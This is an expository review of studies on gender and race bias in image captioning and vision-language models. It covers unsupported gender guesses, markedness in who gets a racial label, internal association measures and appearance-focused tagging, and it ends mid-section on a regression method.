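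Guessing the more common gender can do harm even though the guess is usually right. Women hold 5.1% of US firefighting jobs, according to government figures cited in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). A captioning system that called every masked firefighter a man would therefore be right about 95% of the time, but it would mislabel every woman. The word "man" would also give a blind reader no new information, since the reader could make the same guess from the word "firefighter".

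### Hard cases

Bhargava's (2019) master's thesis, *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, describes a gendered word as an assumption when nothing in the image rules out the other gender. This fits the masked firefighter, but applied strictly it would exclude all gendered words, since no haircut or body shape completely rules out a gender. In practice, whether the person's own appearance gives enough evidence is a matter of judgement.

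Long hair seen from behind is a borderline case. Unlike a snowboard or a kitchen, hair is part of the person, and long hair makes "woman" more likely to be correct. But many men have long hair, and captions rarely include a word like "probably". The caption "a person with long hair, seen from behind" lets readers draw their own conclusion from the visible evidence.

Describing someone as "a person with long hair" may be less neutral than it looks. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected ratings of 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline", from 304 people in the US. Each rater judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the attribute. Of the attributes, 53% were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. Readers may therefore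 picture a man or a woman even when the caption uses neither word. The raters saw each attribute on its own, so the effect in a full caption could differ. Unlike "a woman", though, "a person with long hair" is still accurate if the person is a man.

Pictures of small children usually give fewer clues to gender. One COCO picture shows a child in a school blazer and tie. The child is a boy in two of its five captions, a girl in two and a "child" in one. The picture supports only the last, which loses little information. In experiments reviewed in *Male or Female?*, adults tended to mistake girls' faces for boys', so a confident guess about a child's gender deserves particular doubt.

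A uniform is weaker evidence of gender than hair unless men and women wear different versions of it. It shows someone's job or school, so any conclusion about gender depends on who usually does that job.

### Guesses in the human captions

Bhargava found that the workers who captioned COCO often guessed a person's gender when the picture did not show it. For example, a blurred motorcyclist doing a wheelie is a "man" in three captions and a "person" in two, and a figure asleep under a blanket is a "woman" or "girl" in three captions and a "child" in two. Systems trained on such captions learn to infer gender from context, such as a motorcycle or a blanket.

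Bhargava searched the training set for disagreements among images in which every caption describes one person. In 615 of these images, at least one caption uses a male word and another uses a female word. This figure is not a count of unsupported guesses, because it includes plain mistakes, such as two of five workers calling a clearly visible woman with a surfboard a man, and it misses pictures for which the workers all made the same unsupported assumption. Bhargava had no reliable way to identify the missed pictures, but had the impression that workers assumed "man" much more often than "woman".

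The disagreements suggest that the workers mistook women for men more often than men for women, as Bhargava concludes. In 77 images, four captions use a female word and one uses a male word, while 47 images have the reverse pattern. All the captions agree on a woman in 3,012 images and on a man in 5,058. Relative to those totals, a lone contrary caption was nearly three times as common for women.

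### Adding gender in a separate step

Bhargava's remedy splits captioning into two tasks. First, a program replaces the gendered words in the training captions, so that "man" and "woman" become "person", "boy" and "girl" become "youngster", and "his" and "her" become "its". A system trained on these captions cannot learn to associate motorcycles with men, because the word "man" never appears in them.

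A second network then receives only the part of the picture showing the person, cropped to a rectangle or cut out along the outline of the body. It classifies the person as male, female or indeterminate, and a program puts the matching word into the caption. For the indeterminate class, Bhargava used pictures for which at least four of the five workers had chosen a neutral word. The table shows how often each method chose the right category on pictures showing only one person.

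| Method | Men | Women | Gender unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning system | 85.5% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| Separate step, rectangle | 85.6% | 83.3% | 47.3% |
| Separate step, body outline | 86.0% | 81.0% | 42.9% |

The separate step greatly improved accuracy for women but hardly reduced guessing. When the gender was unclear, the ordinary system used a gendered word in 66 of the 118 captions that mentioned a person, and the network given the rectangle did so in 70 of 133. The network's guesses were less one-sided, with 48 male and 22 female, compared with 55 and 11 for the ordinary system. Removing the surroundings apparently made the guesses more balanced but did not train the network to avoid guessing.

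Weak training data may be part of the cause. The network was trained on only 2,819 indeterminate examples, compared with 14,620 of men and 7,243 of women. The workers also used neutral words more readily for men than for women, so some of the "indeterminate" people may have been visibly male.

Caption quality, as measured by the CIDEr score, fell slightly on the whole test set, from 90.2 to 89.3. It rose on 182 test pictures that pair women with typically male contexts or men with typically female ones, from 76.8 to 84.2 for women and from 70.5 to 82.7 for men.

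Omitting the second step would have prevented all the guesses. Bhargava kept it because people usually mention gender when they can see it, and a captioning system should be able to do the same. Other systems of the period tried to learn within a single model when gender is visible. The Equalizer, by Burns and colleagues, used a confusion loss to discourage guessing from the surroundings. It often used "person" when a face was hidden, but sometimes also when the gender was clear.

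### Faceless workers

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested four newer, openly available vision-language models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InternVL2.5) on pictures made to give no evidence of gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 images for each of 15 occupations, showing figures at work with no visible faces. A human annotator checked every image and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

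The first prompt was "Describe what this person is doing." Across 2,700 descriptions, the two Qwen models and InternVL assigned a gender only once, to a waiter. LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male, but only 2% of the firefighters and none of the chefs, so job stereotypes alone don't explain the pattern.

The second prompt removed the neutral option by asking the model to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model answered "male" in nine of the occupations.

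| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
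| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four models usually classed as female, even though employment statistics show that most hairdressers and cleaners are also women. No model answered "female" for most images of any male-dominated job. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to explain a guess about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male".

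#### Does a forced answer predict a caption?

The table cannot be used to predict captions. The forced choice has no correct answer, so it shows which gender a model defaults to, not how often the model would state that gender unasked. When LLaVA described hairdressers freely, it called 27% of them female and 8% male, but when it had to choose, it called 97% male.

The free descriptions may make the models look more cautious than they are, because the prompt asked about the activity and already contained the word "person", which a model can repeat. A request for alt text would have been a closer test of captioning.

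A fairer version of the forced question would accept "cannot tell" as an answer. *DeepBias* (2026) tests for stereotyped judgements with questions that offer a yes, a no and an option such as "cannot determine", which is always the correct answer because the evidence is insufficient. The same format would show whether the four models still choose "male" when they can decline.

People often assign a gender to a pictured person even when the picture doesn't show one and they are free to say they don't know. Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair, loose clothes and no explicit signs of gender. The students could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know". They mostly answered "male" and chose "I don't know" only 6% to 8% of the time. Adding a child to the drawing reduced the lead of "male" over "female"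 by 32 percentage points, and showing the adult helping the child reduced it by 39. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have avoided "I don't know" because it felt like an undesirable answer in a university setting.

People also default to male when they look at something that has no gender. In *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, hospital patients looked at face-like patterns in objects, and more than 80% of the genders they assigned were male. The models' default therefore resembles a human one and could plausibly come from captions written by people. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that the number of men in the training data fully explains the models' default, because it appears even for occupations that mostly employ women.

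#### Were the figures really ambiguous?

A more serious worry is that an image generator might give faceless hairdressers broad shoulders or a masculine stance, which would make "male" a reasonable reading. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that image generators asked for "a human" disproportionately produce men. They relied on one annotator to catch such signs, and judgements of obscured figures vary. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a human rater was more willing than an automated scorer to infer gender when, for example, a face was hidden. Several annotators with an "unsure" option would have given firmer evidence that the figures were ambiguous.

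The researchers report that the models' answers were similar for real and generated images of construction workers and nurses. This is only weak evidence that the findings from generated images apply to real photographs, because they used just ten photographs for each job and mixed doctors in with the nurses. They also did not test photographs of real hairdressers, florists or cleaners, for whom the male answers were most surprising.

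The four models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none is a leading commercial system. The experiment shows that a model can write neutral descriptions and still have a strong male default, but the best models of late 2026 may not have that default.

### Associations inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested whether the models associated the faceless hairdressers with men throughout their processing or only in the final answer. A vision-language model represents the patches of a picture as vectors, or lists of numbers, which each layer revises. The researchers measured how close these vectors came to male and female words, using a metric they call the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS).

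The metric builds on a method from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, that interprets a patch by finding the text whose internal vectors most resemble it. A patch showing a building, for example, may lie close to the vector for "stories" in a sentence about a tall building. For LALS, the reference text is a balanced list of words such as "woman", "mother", "man" and "father". Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1. The score of patch t at layer ℓ is the average over its k nearest words:

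LALS(t, ℓ) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here g is the value of each word, and k is 20 in the main experiments. If 13 of the 20 nearest words are female and 7 are male, the score is (13 − 7) / 20 = 0.3. A score of +1 means the nearest words are all female, −1 means they are all male, and 0 means they are balanced. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

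The metric passed some basic checks. Ten images without people scored close to zero, and adding a visible man or woman to a scene moved the score in the expected direction at that person's position. Shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal.

In the faceless images, the scores followed three patterns. For firefighters and construction workers, the association was male in the early layers and generally grew stronger. For nurses and makeup artists, it was female, peaked about three quarters of the way through the network and then weakened without disappearing. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a moderate female association in the middle layers fell sharply near the end and in several cases became male. The four models' combined answers for these occupations were also mostly "male". No occupation had a male association in the middle layers and mostly "female"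 answers.

The decline was mildest in LLaVA, where the female association shrank towards zero but did not become male. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, showed the same pattern more weakly. The researchers infer that the asymmetry begins in the earlier training and that instruction training amplifies it.

Clothing colour had a large effect. A pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue ones. The pictures therefore contained gender cues for the models, even if a human annotator saw none. A model may have learned to treat pink clothes as evidence that someone is a woman, although they are poor grounds for that conclusion.

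#### Does the female association affect the answer?

To test whether an association inside a model influences what the model writes, Marin-Llobet and colleagues edited Qwen2-VL's representations of image patches at a middle layer, removing the direction that separates female words from male ones. The share of "female" answers to the forced question fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations as the researchers increased its strength. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The samples were small, at 20 or 30 images per occupation, but the effects were large and in the expected directions.

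The evidence that late layers suppress the female association is weaker. By then, the model may already have passed the information it needs from the patches to the words of the prompt, so a fading signal in the patches need not cause a male answer. This would fit the study's finding that adding the female direction to the patches in late layers did not change the answer. The researchers note that the addition was also proportionally smaller in those layers, and they leave open which components make the signal fade.

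The measurement method is another source of doubt. Krojer and colleagues could find a meaningful interpretation for only 68% of image patches on average, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues did not test how much their curves depend on this method. However, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) got a broadly similar result with a different approach in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*. They measured fairness layer by layer and found that it peaked before the last layer and then dropped suddenly.

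A September 2026 experiment supports only part of this account. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then swapped the gender in the question. One layer at a time, they partly replaced the model's internal activity for the swapped question with its activity for the original one, and measured how much the answer changed. In LLaVA-1.5, the answer changed most when they did this in the deepest language layers.

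This confirms that late layers can affect answers about gender, but it doesn't show that they filter out female associations. The photographs had gender labels, and the replacement covered the words of the question as well as the image. Replacing everything so close to the output should change the answer. The researchers also estimated that almost none of the effect passed through these layers without interference. In a separate test, they weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 and found that a layer's sensitivity to replacement correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much weakening it changed the bias score, so the method is a poor guide to which layers to repair.

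A model's internal associations could matter even if they never reach a caption, because some image-search and ranking systems use the model's vectors directly. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to the faceless florists and preschool teachers showed women, although the models mostly answered "male" for the same florists. A search system built on these vectors might therefore inherit a female stereotype even when the model's written answers favor men. But the reference pictures showed women in indoor service settings and men doing physical work outdoors, so the pictures may have matched because of their settings rather than the people in them.

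## Whose race or gender is named

A system that writes "a Black man" for Black men and "a man" for white men makes no errors but treats the two groups unequally. The inequality appears only in the mention rate, which is the share of each group's captions that state an attribute such as race.

If 60 of 1,000 captions of Black people name their race, and 5 of 1,000 captions of white people do, the rates are 6% and 0.5%. Their ratio is 12 and their difference is 5.5 percentage points. The ratio shows how unequal the rates are, and the difference shows how many more captions per 100 name race for one group than for the other. If one group's rate is zero, the ratio isn't meaningful.

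Linguists call the underlying habit markedness. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains that one category serves as the default and needs no label, while speakers label the others. In English, for example, "lion" can refer to either sex, but the ending of "lioness" marks the animal as female. Scholars have extended the idea to people, arguing that speakers tend to name other identities but leave whiteness and maleness unstated.

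The default can change with the subject. Van Miltenburg (2016) gives the examples "female surgeon" and "male nurse" in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, where speakers mention a person's sex because it isn't the one they expect for the job. A single label proves little, because someone who captions a picture "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a helpful detail. The label becomes evidence of bias if captions of boys' games usually say only "a basketball game".

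Readers may still assume a person's race or gender when a caption leaves it out. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which masculine words meant to cover everyone made listeners think of men, even when told to take the words generically. Readers who are used to seeing race named only for some people may likewise assume that "a man" is white.

### Race in human captions

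Zhao and colleagues searched the human-written captions in COCO's 2014 training set for racial terms. They read the captions themselves when a word such as "white" or "black" could refer to something other than race. The caption writers named race for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black.

The rate for Black people is 18 times the rate for white people. Since 0.03% is a rounded figure, the exact ratio could be anywhere from about 15 to 22. Both rates are very low. In 10,000 descriptions of each group, writers would mention race about 54 times for Black people and 3 times for white people. Someone who read a few hundred COCO captions could easily see no racial terms and conclude that the writers had ignored race.

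Zhao and colleagues had labels of perceived skin tone only for the validation pictures, so they calculated the rates by assuming that the training pictures showed the same mix of people. The gap would remain unless this assumption were badly wrong. If the training set had twice as many Black people as they assumed, the ratio would still be about nine.

Counting racial words alone would have hidden most of the disparity, because COCO has about nine times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. If white and Black people appear in roughly those proportions, captions that name a Black person's race outnumber those that name a white person's by only about two to one.

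When writers named a white person's race, they also mentioned someone of another race in the same caption 26.9% of the time, as in "the white woman and Black woman". Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that writers treat white as the norm and mention it mainly when there is a contrast. But nearly three quarters of the mentions had no contrast, so writers must have had other reasons too.

Van Miltenburg found a similar pattern in a preliminary search of Flickr30K captions for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby". The search only found pictures where at least one of the five captions mentioned the baby's ethnicity. For these pictures, an average of 60% of the captions mentioned ethnicity for Asian babies, 40% for Black babies and 20% for white babies. These figures are upper bounds because they exclude pictures whose captions never mentioned ethnicity. The lowest possible result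 was 20%, or one caption in five.

To get a denominator, van Miltenburg then hand-sorted all 697 pictures whose captions contain the word "baby". Of these, 73 showed no baby and 18 fitted none of the three groups. Combining the two counts gives the shares below.

| Babies | Pictures | Pictures with ethnicity marked in at least one caption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
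| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

Very few pictures were marked, so the exact ratios mean little. The search would also have missed wording such as "a baby with dark skin", and in some of the Asian pictures the caption writers had marked the mother instead of the baby. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in COCO, and because the pictures show babies, the subjects' jobs or behaviour can't explain why writers mentioned ethnicity.

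### The same pictures in other languages

In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) compared English, German and Dutch captions of 1,014 Flickr30K pictures to find out whether this was specific to English. Each picture had five captions in each language. They collected the Dutch captions themselves, using the same task design as for the other two languages so that differences in the instructions would not affect the results.

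Writers in all three languages often marked people who weren't white with words such as "black", "dark-skinned" or "Chinese". Dutch and German writers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast that person with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture, and English writers did the same with five exceptions. English and German writers used ethnic labels slightly more often than Dutch writers, but the researchers caution against concluding that Americans and Germans are more racist.

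The researchers suggest several reasons for naming ethnicity. Writers often did so when people wore traditional outfits, including Scotsmen in kilts, and such clothes are meant to signal membership of a group. Writers who find a picture dull may also mention ethnicity because they still have to produce a caption and worry that a very general one will be rejected. Neither reason explains why writers so rarely use "white" for people in ordinary clothes. The researchers suggest markedness as the explanation, noting that white people are the majority in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands.

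All three countries have white majorities, so the comparison can't show whether writers treat whiteness as the default or whichever group is most familiar to them. Captions from Asia suggest that familiarity matters. English-speaking writers called a woman in one picture "Asian", while Chinese writers called her "middle-aged". The researchers who collected the Chinese captions suggested that Asian faces were too common to stand out to those writers. Japanese writers captioning COCO pictures, most of which come from Europe and the United States, often used words like "foreign" and "overseas" until the organisers changed the instructions to prevent this.

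These are anecdotes, as van Miltenburg and colleagues point out, and nobody had measured how common such cases are. But the Chinese example is informative because both sets of writers described the same picture. The difference must come from the writers or their languages, not from something in the woman's appearance that everyone would find worth mentioning. So a system trained on captions from one country may learn that country's idea of who needs a label.

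### What captioning systems learned

Zhao and colleagues also searched for racial terms in the captions produced by six systems trained on COCO, three of them older designs and three using transformers. Only one system, which used transformers, ever named anyone's race. Even DiscCap, an older system with extra training to make its captions distinctive, used no racial terms.

The exception was a model called Transformer. It used racial descriptors in 2 captions and cultural ones, such as nationalities, in 12. For 10 of these 14 pictures, no human caption contained either kind of descriptor. In one example, both the model and a human writer used "Asian". In two others, the model wrote "Indian" and "Mexican", and the researchers judged that neither word applied.

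The model was therefore not just repeating what people had mentioned about these pictures. Zhao and colleagues worry that such models pick up false associations and assign descriptors by stereotype. This result shows that a model can add unsupported labels, but fourteen captions are too few to show whether it labels some groups more often than others.

One possible reason the other systems don't mention race is that racial terms are rare in the training captions. The researchers tested this explanation on AoANet, one of the transformer systems, by comparing "Japanese" with two unrelated words that were about as rare.

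| Word | Uses in training captions | Uses in AoANet's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 69 | 0 |
| uncooked | 88 | 2 |
| soaked | 61 | 6 |

"Soaked" was rarer than "Japanese" in training, yet AoANet used "soaked" six times and never used "Japanese". Zhao and colleagues conclude that rarity can't be the whole explanation. They are probably right, but three words are too few for a strong test. If AoANet had used "Japanese" at the same rate as "uncooked", it would have produced the word only once or twice, so its absence could be due to chance. At the rate for "soaked", it would have produced the word about seven times. "Japanese" can also describe food or writing, so some of its 69 training uses may not refer to people.

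A more likely explanation is that people rarely use a word for race even when it would fit. These systems look for the most probable caption. If human writers mention race for about 1 in 200 Black people, "a man" will nearly always be more probable than "a Black man", however many examples the system has seen. By contrast, a word like "soaked" can be rare overall but still be the most probable choice for a picture of someone dripping wet. This explanation would account for both results, but the study did not test it.

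If this explanation is correct, the older systems' omissions were a side effect of short captions and cautious word choice, so they do not show that newer models will leave out the same details. A system that writes a paragraph has room for details that only one person in 200 would include in a one-sentence caption.

### "Surfer" or "woman"

Captions usually mention everyone's gender, unlike their race, so what the gendered word replaces is more revealing than whether it appears. Someone who must choose one name for a woman on a surfboard can call her "a woman" or "a surfer", but not both. Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, tested whether people make this choice differently for women and men.

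One study used ManyNames, a dataset of pictures that each have something highlighted. For each picture, about 36 people each gave one name for the highlighted thing. The study selected pictures of people playing sports that had received at least one sports name, such as "surfer" or "tennis player", and at least one of the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". This left 527 pictures of women and girls and 1,219 of men and boys. The study then calculated, for each picture, what share of the sports and gendered names were sports names.

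In one picture of a woman surfing, 16 people wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For a man surfing, 24 wrote "surfer" and 6 wrote "man". The table shows the average share of sports names across all the pictures and the results for a model trained on ManyNames.

| Who chose the names | Women and girls | Men and boys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.9% | 46.2% | 11.3 points |
| Model | 36.6% | 48.5% | 11.9 points |

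Gendered words made up about 65% of the names people gave to women and girls, compared with 54% for men and boys. This fits the idea that people treat a male athlete as the default. Harrison and colleagues consider the difference a representational harm because it makes female athletes less visible as athletes.

The model reproduced the human gap. It gives each possible name a probability, so the researchers could measure its preferences the same way they measured people's. They found no evidence that it made the bias worse. However, only 89 of the test pictures met their criteria, and 34 of those showed women or girls, so the sample was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

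The human result is based on far more pictures, but the analysis compared them by gender alone, so the gap may have other causes. If more of the men were in team uniform or in the middle of a match, people would have had better reason to call them players. The share of sports names also varied widely within each gender, with standard deviations of 17 and 19 points, so many pictures of women had a higher share than many pictures of men.

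The researchers took gender from the names people wrote, which could also have widened the gap. When a surfer is too far away for anyone to tell their gender, most people will write "surfer", and a few may guess "man", since people tend to assume that an unclear figure is male. That picture would then count as showing a man, with a high share of sports names. Separate gender labels with an "unsure" option would avoid this problem.

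ManyNames annotators each give a single name, whereas a caption can include both gender and sport. *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) contrasts two ways of including both. "A man playing basketball" describes what someone is doing at the moment, while "a male basketball player" presents the sport as part of who he is. Harrison and colleagues think it plausible that the bias they found extends to captioning, but they did not measure it there.

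### How often current models name race and gender

Few published mention rates exist for the models of 2025 and 2026. The clearest recent figures are for gender and come from Xiang and colleagues, who call the measure the reveal rate. They asked each model to describe COCO pictures in one sentence each, then counted the captions that contained a word from a list of gendered terms.

Qwen-VL, the oldest of the six models tested, mentioned gender in about 95% of its captions of men and 97% of its captions of women when its prompt included example captions. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Every example caption contained a gendered word, which encouraged the model to use one too, and the researchers kept only pictures for which human writers had mentioned gender. Mention rates should therefore be reported with a description of the pictures and the prompt. The gap of about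 two points fits the idea that women's gender is mentioned more often, but it has little practical importance because nearly every caption named gender.

For race, researchers have mostly published lists of words that models use more for one group than another. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used ten sets of pictures that were alike except for the race and gender of the people in them. It compared all the text the models wrote about Black subjects with all the text they wrote about white subjects. It reports that the models frequently used "Black" and "African-American" for Black subjects but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white subjects.

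This is good evidence that vision-language models still reproduce the human habit, since the settings could not explain the difference. However, it is based on only ten scenes, and some of the text was invented life stories, which offer more opportunity to mention race than a caption does.

*VisBias* (2025) compared descriptions of several groups with descriptions of white men. "Asian" was among the most distinctive words for Asian people in descriptions by GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision, but not in those by GPT-4o. These rankings don't measure how often a model names race, so GPT-4o may have used "Asian" occasionally, but not distinctively enough to rank with words such as "desk" and "laptop". Description length also varied, from about 61 words and punctuation marks for Gemini to 140 for GPT-4V. A fair comparison between models would control for length, because a longer description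 has more chances to mention race.

Another approach looks for markedness in CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. For each face, researchers checked whether CLIP rated a neutral description, such as "a photo of a person", as a better match than one naming the person's race. With i for the picture's vector, and n and m for those of the neutral and the specific description, the score for a group of N pictures is:

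markedness = 100% × (number of pictures where cos(i, n) > cos(i, m)) / N

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. Despite the score's name, a high value means that CLIP tends to match faces with text that leaves the group unlabelled. According to *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), the scores for white faces were 51%, 54% and 33% in three datasets. The scores for the other groups were significantly lower in two of the datasets.

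The study interprets this as evidence that white is CLIP's default race. The comparison between groups supports that, but the default is weak, since CLIP scored the neutral description higher for only about half of the white faces in two datasets and a third of those in the other. CLIP also only scores text it is given, so its scores don't directly show how often a captioning system that uses it mentions race.

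Wan and colleagues observe that recent models increasingly describe visible features instead of naming identities. Mention rates may therefore be falling, but that alone wouldn't make captions more equal. A model that stopped writing "white" and halved its use of "Black" would name race less often for both groups but still label only one.

None of these studies reports how often a current model's ordinary captions mention race or age for each group. Researchers could measure this fairly simply by giving leading models matched pictures of people from different groups, asking for alt text, and reporting the share of captions that name each attribute. For now, the clearest figure for race is still the COCO ratio of 18, which comes from captions that people wrote in the 2010s.

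### What keyword counts miss

Most of these rates come from searching captions for a list of words, and some of those words have other meanings. "Black" and "white" usually describe clothes, dogs or walls. Van Miltenburg's search for white babies found seven pictures, two of which had captions about a white baby stroller. Captions so rarely mention that a person is white that a few false matches could make the rate for white people look much higher than it is and hide a gap between groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* warns that a caption may also match a keyword only because it quotes text visible in the picture.

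Lists also miss words because terms for ethnicity change over time and vary between writers. Flickr30K's captions include "oriental", "foreign" and "tribal" as well as "Asian" and "African-American", and a list made today might leave out the dated terms. Other words imply race without naming it. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* found that models used "urban", "ethnic" and "diverse" more for Black subjects, and notes that such words can be euphemisms for "Black". "Blonde" and "brunette" are indirect markers of whiteness, so counting only direct labels may exaggerate how often writers leave whiteness unmentioned.

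Lists of gendered words have similar problems. Xiang and colleagues used a masculine list that includes "actor", although many captions use the word for women. Their feminine list includes "queen", so "a man sits on a queen bed" would count as naming both genders. Neither list includes "businessman" or "grandmother", so a caption with no other gendered word would count as neutral.

Matching captions against a word list, even a perfect one, doesn't show whom a word describes. If a picture shows a Black woman and a white woman, a caption containing "Black" names only one woman's race, but a simple count assigns it to the whole picture. Flickr30K Entities, which expands the dataset, links each phrase to the person or object it refers to. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen used these links to collect phrases about people and sorted their descriptive words into 20 categories, including age, ethnicity,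 religion and weight. The same method would give a separate mention rate for each category and would exclude "white" when it describes a stroller, but it requires links that people have checked, which new model captions don't have.

Descriptions such as "a chiseled jawline" are harder still, because they can suggest a gender without using a gendered word. Wan and colleagues trained a language model to predict how strongly American readers associate such phrases with women, men and non-binary people. For phrases it had not seen in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with readers' ratings (1 would be perfect). Researchers could use the model to estimate the gender a caption implies, but Wan and colleagues have so far applied it only to descriptions of characters in fiction published before 1923.

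## Unequal description of appearance, clothing and character

A caption can be accurate and leave out race, yet still describe a woman by her hair where it would describe a man by his job. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for this kind of bias. Among pictures with the same content, a system is biased if it mentions something more often for one group than for another. For example, if the men and women in a set of photographs wear suits equally often, an unbiased system mentions suits equally often for both.

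The test is hard to apply because photographs of different groups rarely have the same content. Researchers have chosen unusually uniform photographs, corrected for the objects in view, paired similar pictures, or generated near-identical ones. Each method leaves something uncontrolled, which limits what researchers can conclude.

### Tags for politicians' portraits

Schwemmer and colleagues submitted the official portraits of members of the US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image tagger, and sorted the tags by topic. Everyone in the portraits has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background. After controlling for age, race and party, they estimated that a woman's portrait received 5.3 tags about physical traits and the body, compared with 1.8 for a man's. Men's portraits received more tags about occupation, 4.7 compared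 with 3 for women's.

The bias is clearest in the tags for hair. The service gave the tag "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. The researchers checked the portraits by hand and found that 98% of the women had visible hair and 90% of the men had hair on the top of the head. This difference is too small to explain the gap in tags.

The service tagged more than 90% of the women as smiling but less than 25% of the men, while the researchers judged that 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling. They still advise against using this tag to measure bias, because many expressions were borderline and people disagree about what counts as a smile.

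Clothing tags, by contrast, were more common for men. Part of that gap may reflect differences in dress, since none of the congresswomen wore a necktie. The researchers also tried Amazon's tagging service, which labelled some congresswomen "girl" and "kid", although everyone in the portraits was at least 34.

The audit examined tags rather than captions. A tagger can list "hairstyle" and "businessperson" side by side, but a ten-word caption that mentions hair has less room for anything else. A captioning system also learns from sentences that people wrote, so its output may differ from a tagger's. The audit is therefore evidence about image recognition in 2020 and a reason to look for the same pattern in captions. The pattern has persisted in tagging. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that another commercial service, Clarifai, assigned tags about beauty mostly to females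 and tags about education mostly to males.

People may also expect remarks about looks to be about women. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the American raters judged physical descriptions, on average, more likely to be said of a woman than of a man. The researchers note that their list may simply have contained more descriptions thought of as feminine.

### Finding where a difference begins

Wang and colleagues studied captions by VinVL, which at the time led the rankings for captioning COCO. They used 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, and compared up to four descriptions of each picture:

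- human labels, which list the objects, attributes and relationships that people had marked in the picture
- system labels, produced by VinVL's vision model
- human captions
- system captions, written by VinVL's language model from the vision model's output

Suppose a woman in a picture wears a tie and VinVL's caption leaves it out. If the human labels include the tie but the system labels do not, the vision model missed it. If the system labels include it, the language model left it out when writing the caption. If the human captions also tend to leave out ties on women, the system may have learned to do so from them.

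Conceptual Captions has no human labels, so the researchers used its human captions as the standard. That comparison cannot reveal any bias that the caption writers shared with the system.

Labels and sentences are hard to compare directly, so a program broke each caption into parts, as the SPICE score does, and assigned each word its most common dictionary meaning. This sometimes produced errors, such as classifying "controller", which in captions often means a video game device, as a kind of accountant.

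#### Ties and dresses

Wang and colleagues tested whether VinVL mentioned an object equally often for different groups when the object really was in the picture. For each of the 500 most common types of object, they collected the COCO pictures that contained it along with a person of known perceived gender, and recorded whether the caption mentioned the object. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of a mention:

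log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + c·g

The 1,000 values of x give the size and position of each type of object in the picture, since a large object in the centre is more likely to appear in a caption. The variable g is the perceived gender of the largest person. If c is zero, gender makes no difference once the model accounts for size and position. The researchers fitted the model up to 1,000 times per object, each time on a different random 70% of the pictures, and kept the objects whose 95% interval for c excluded zero.

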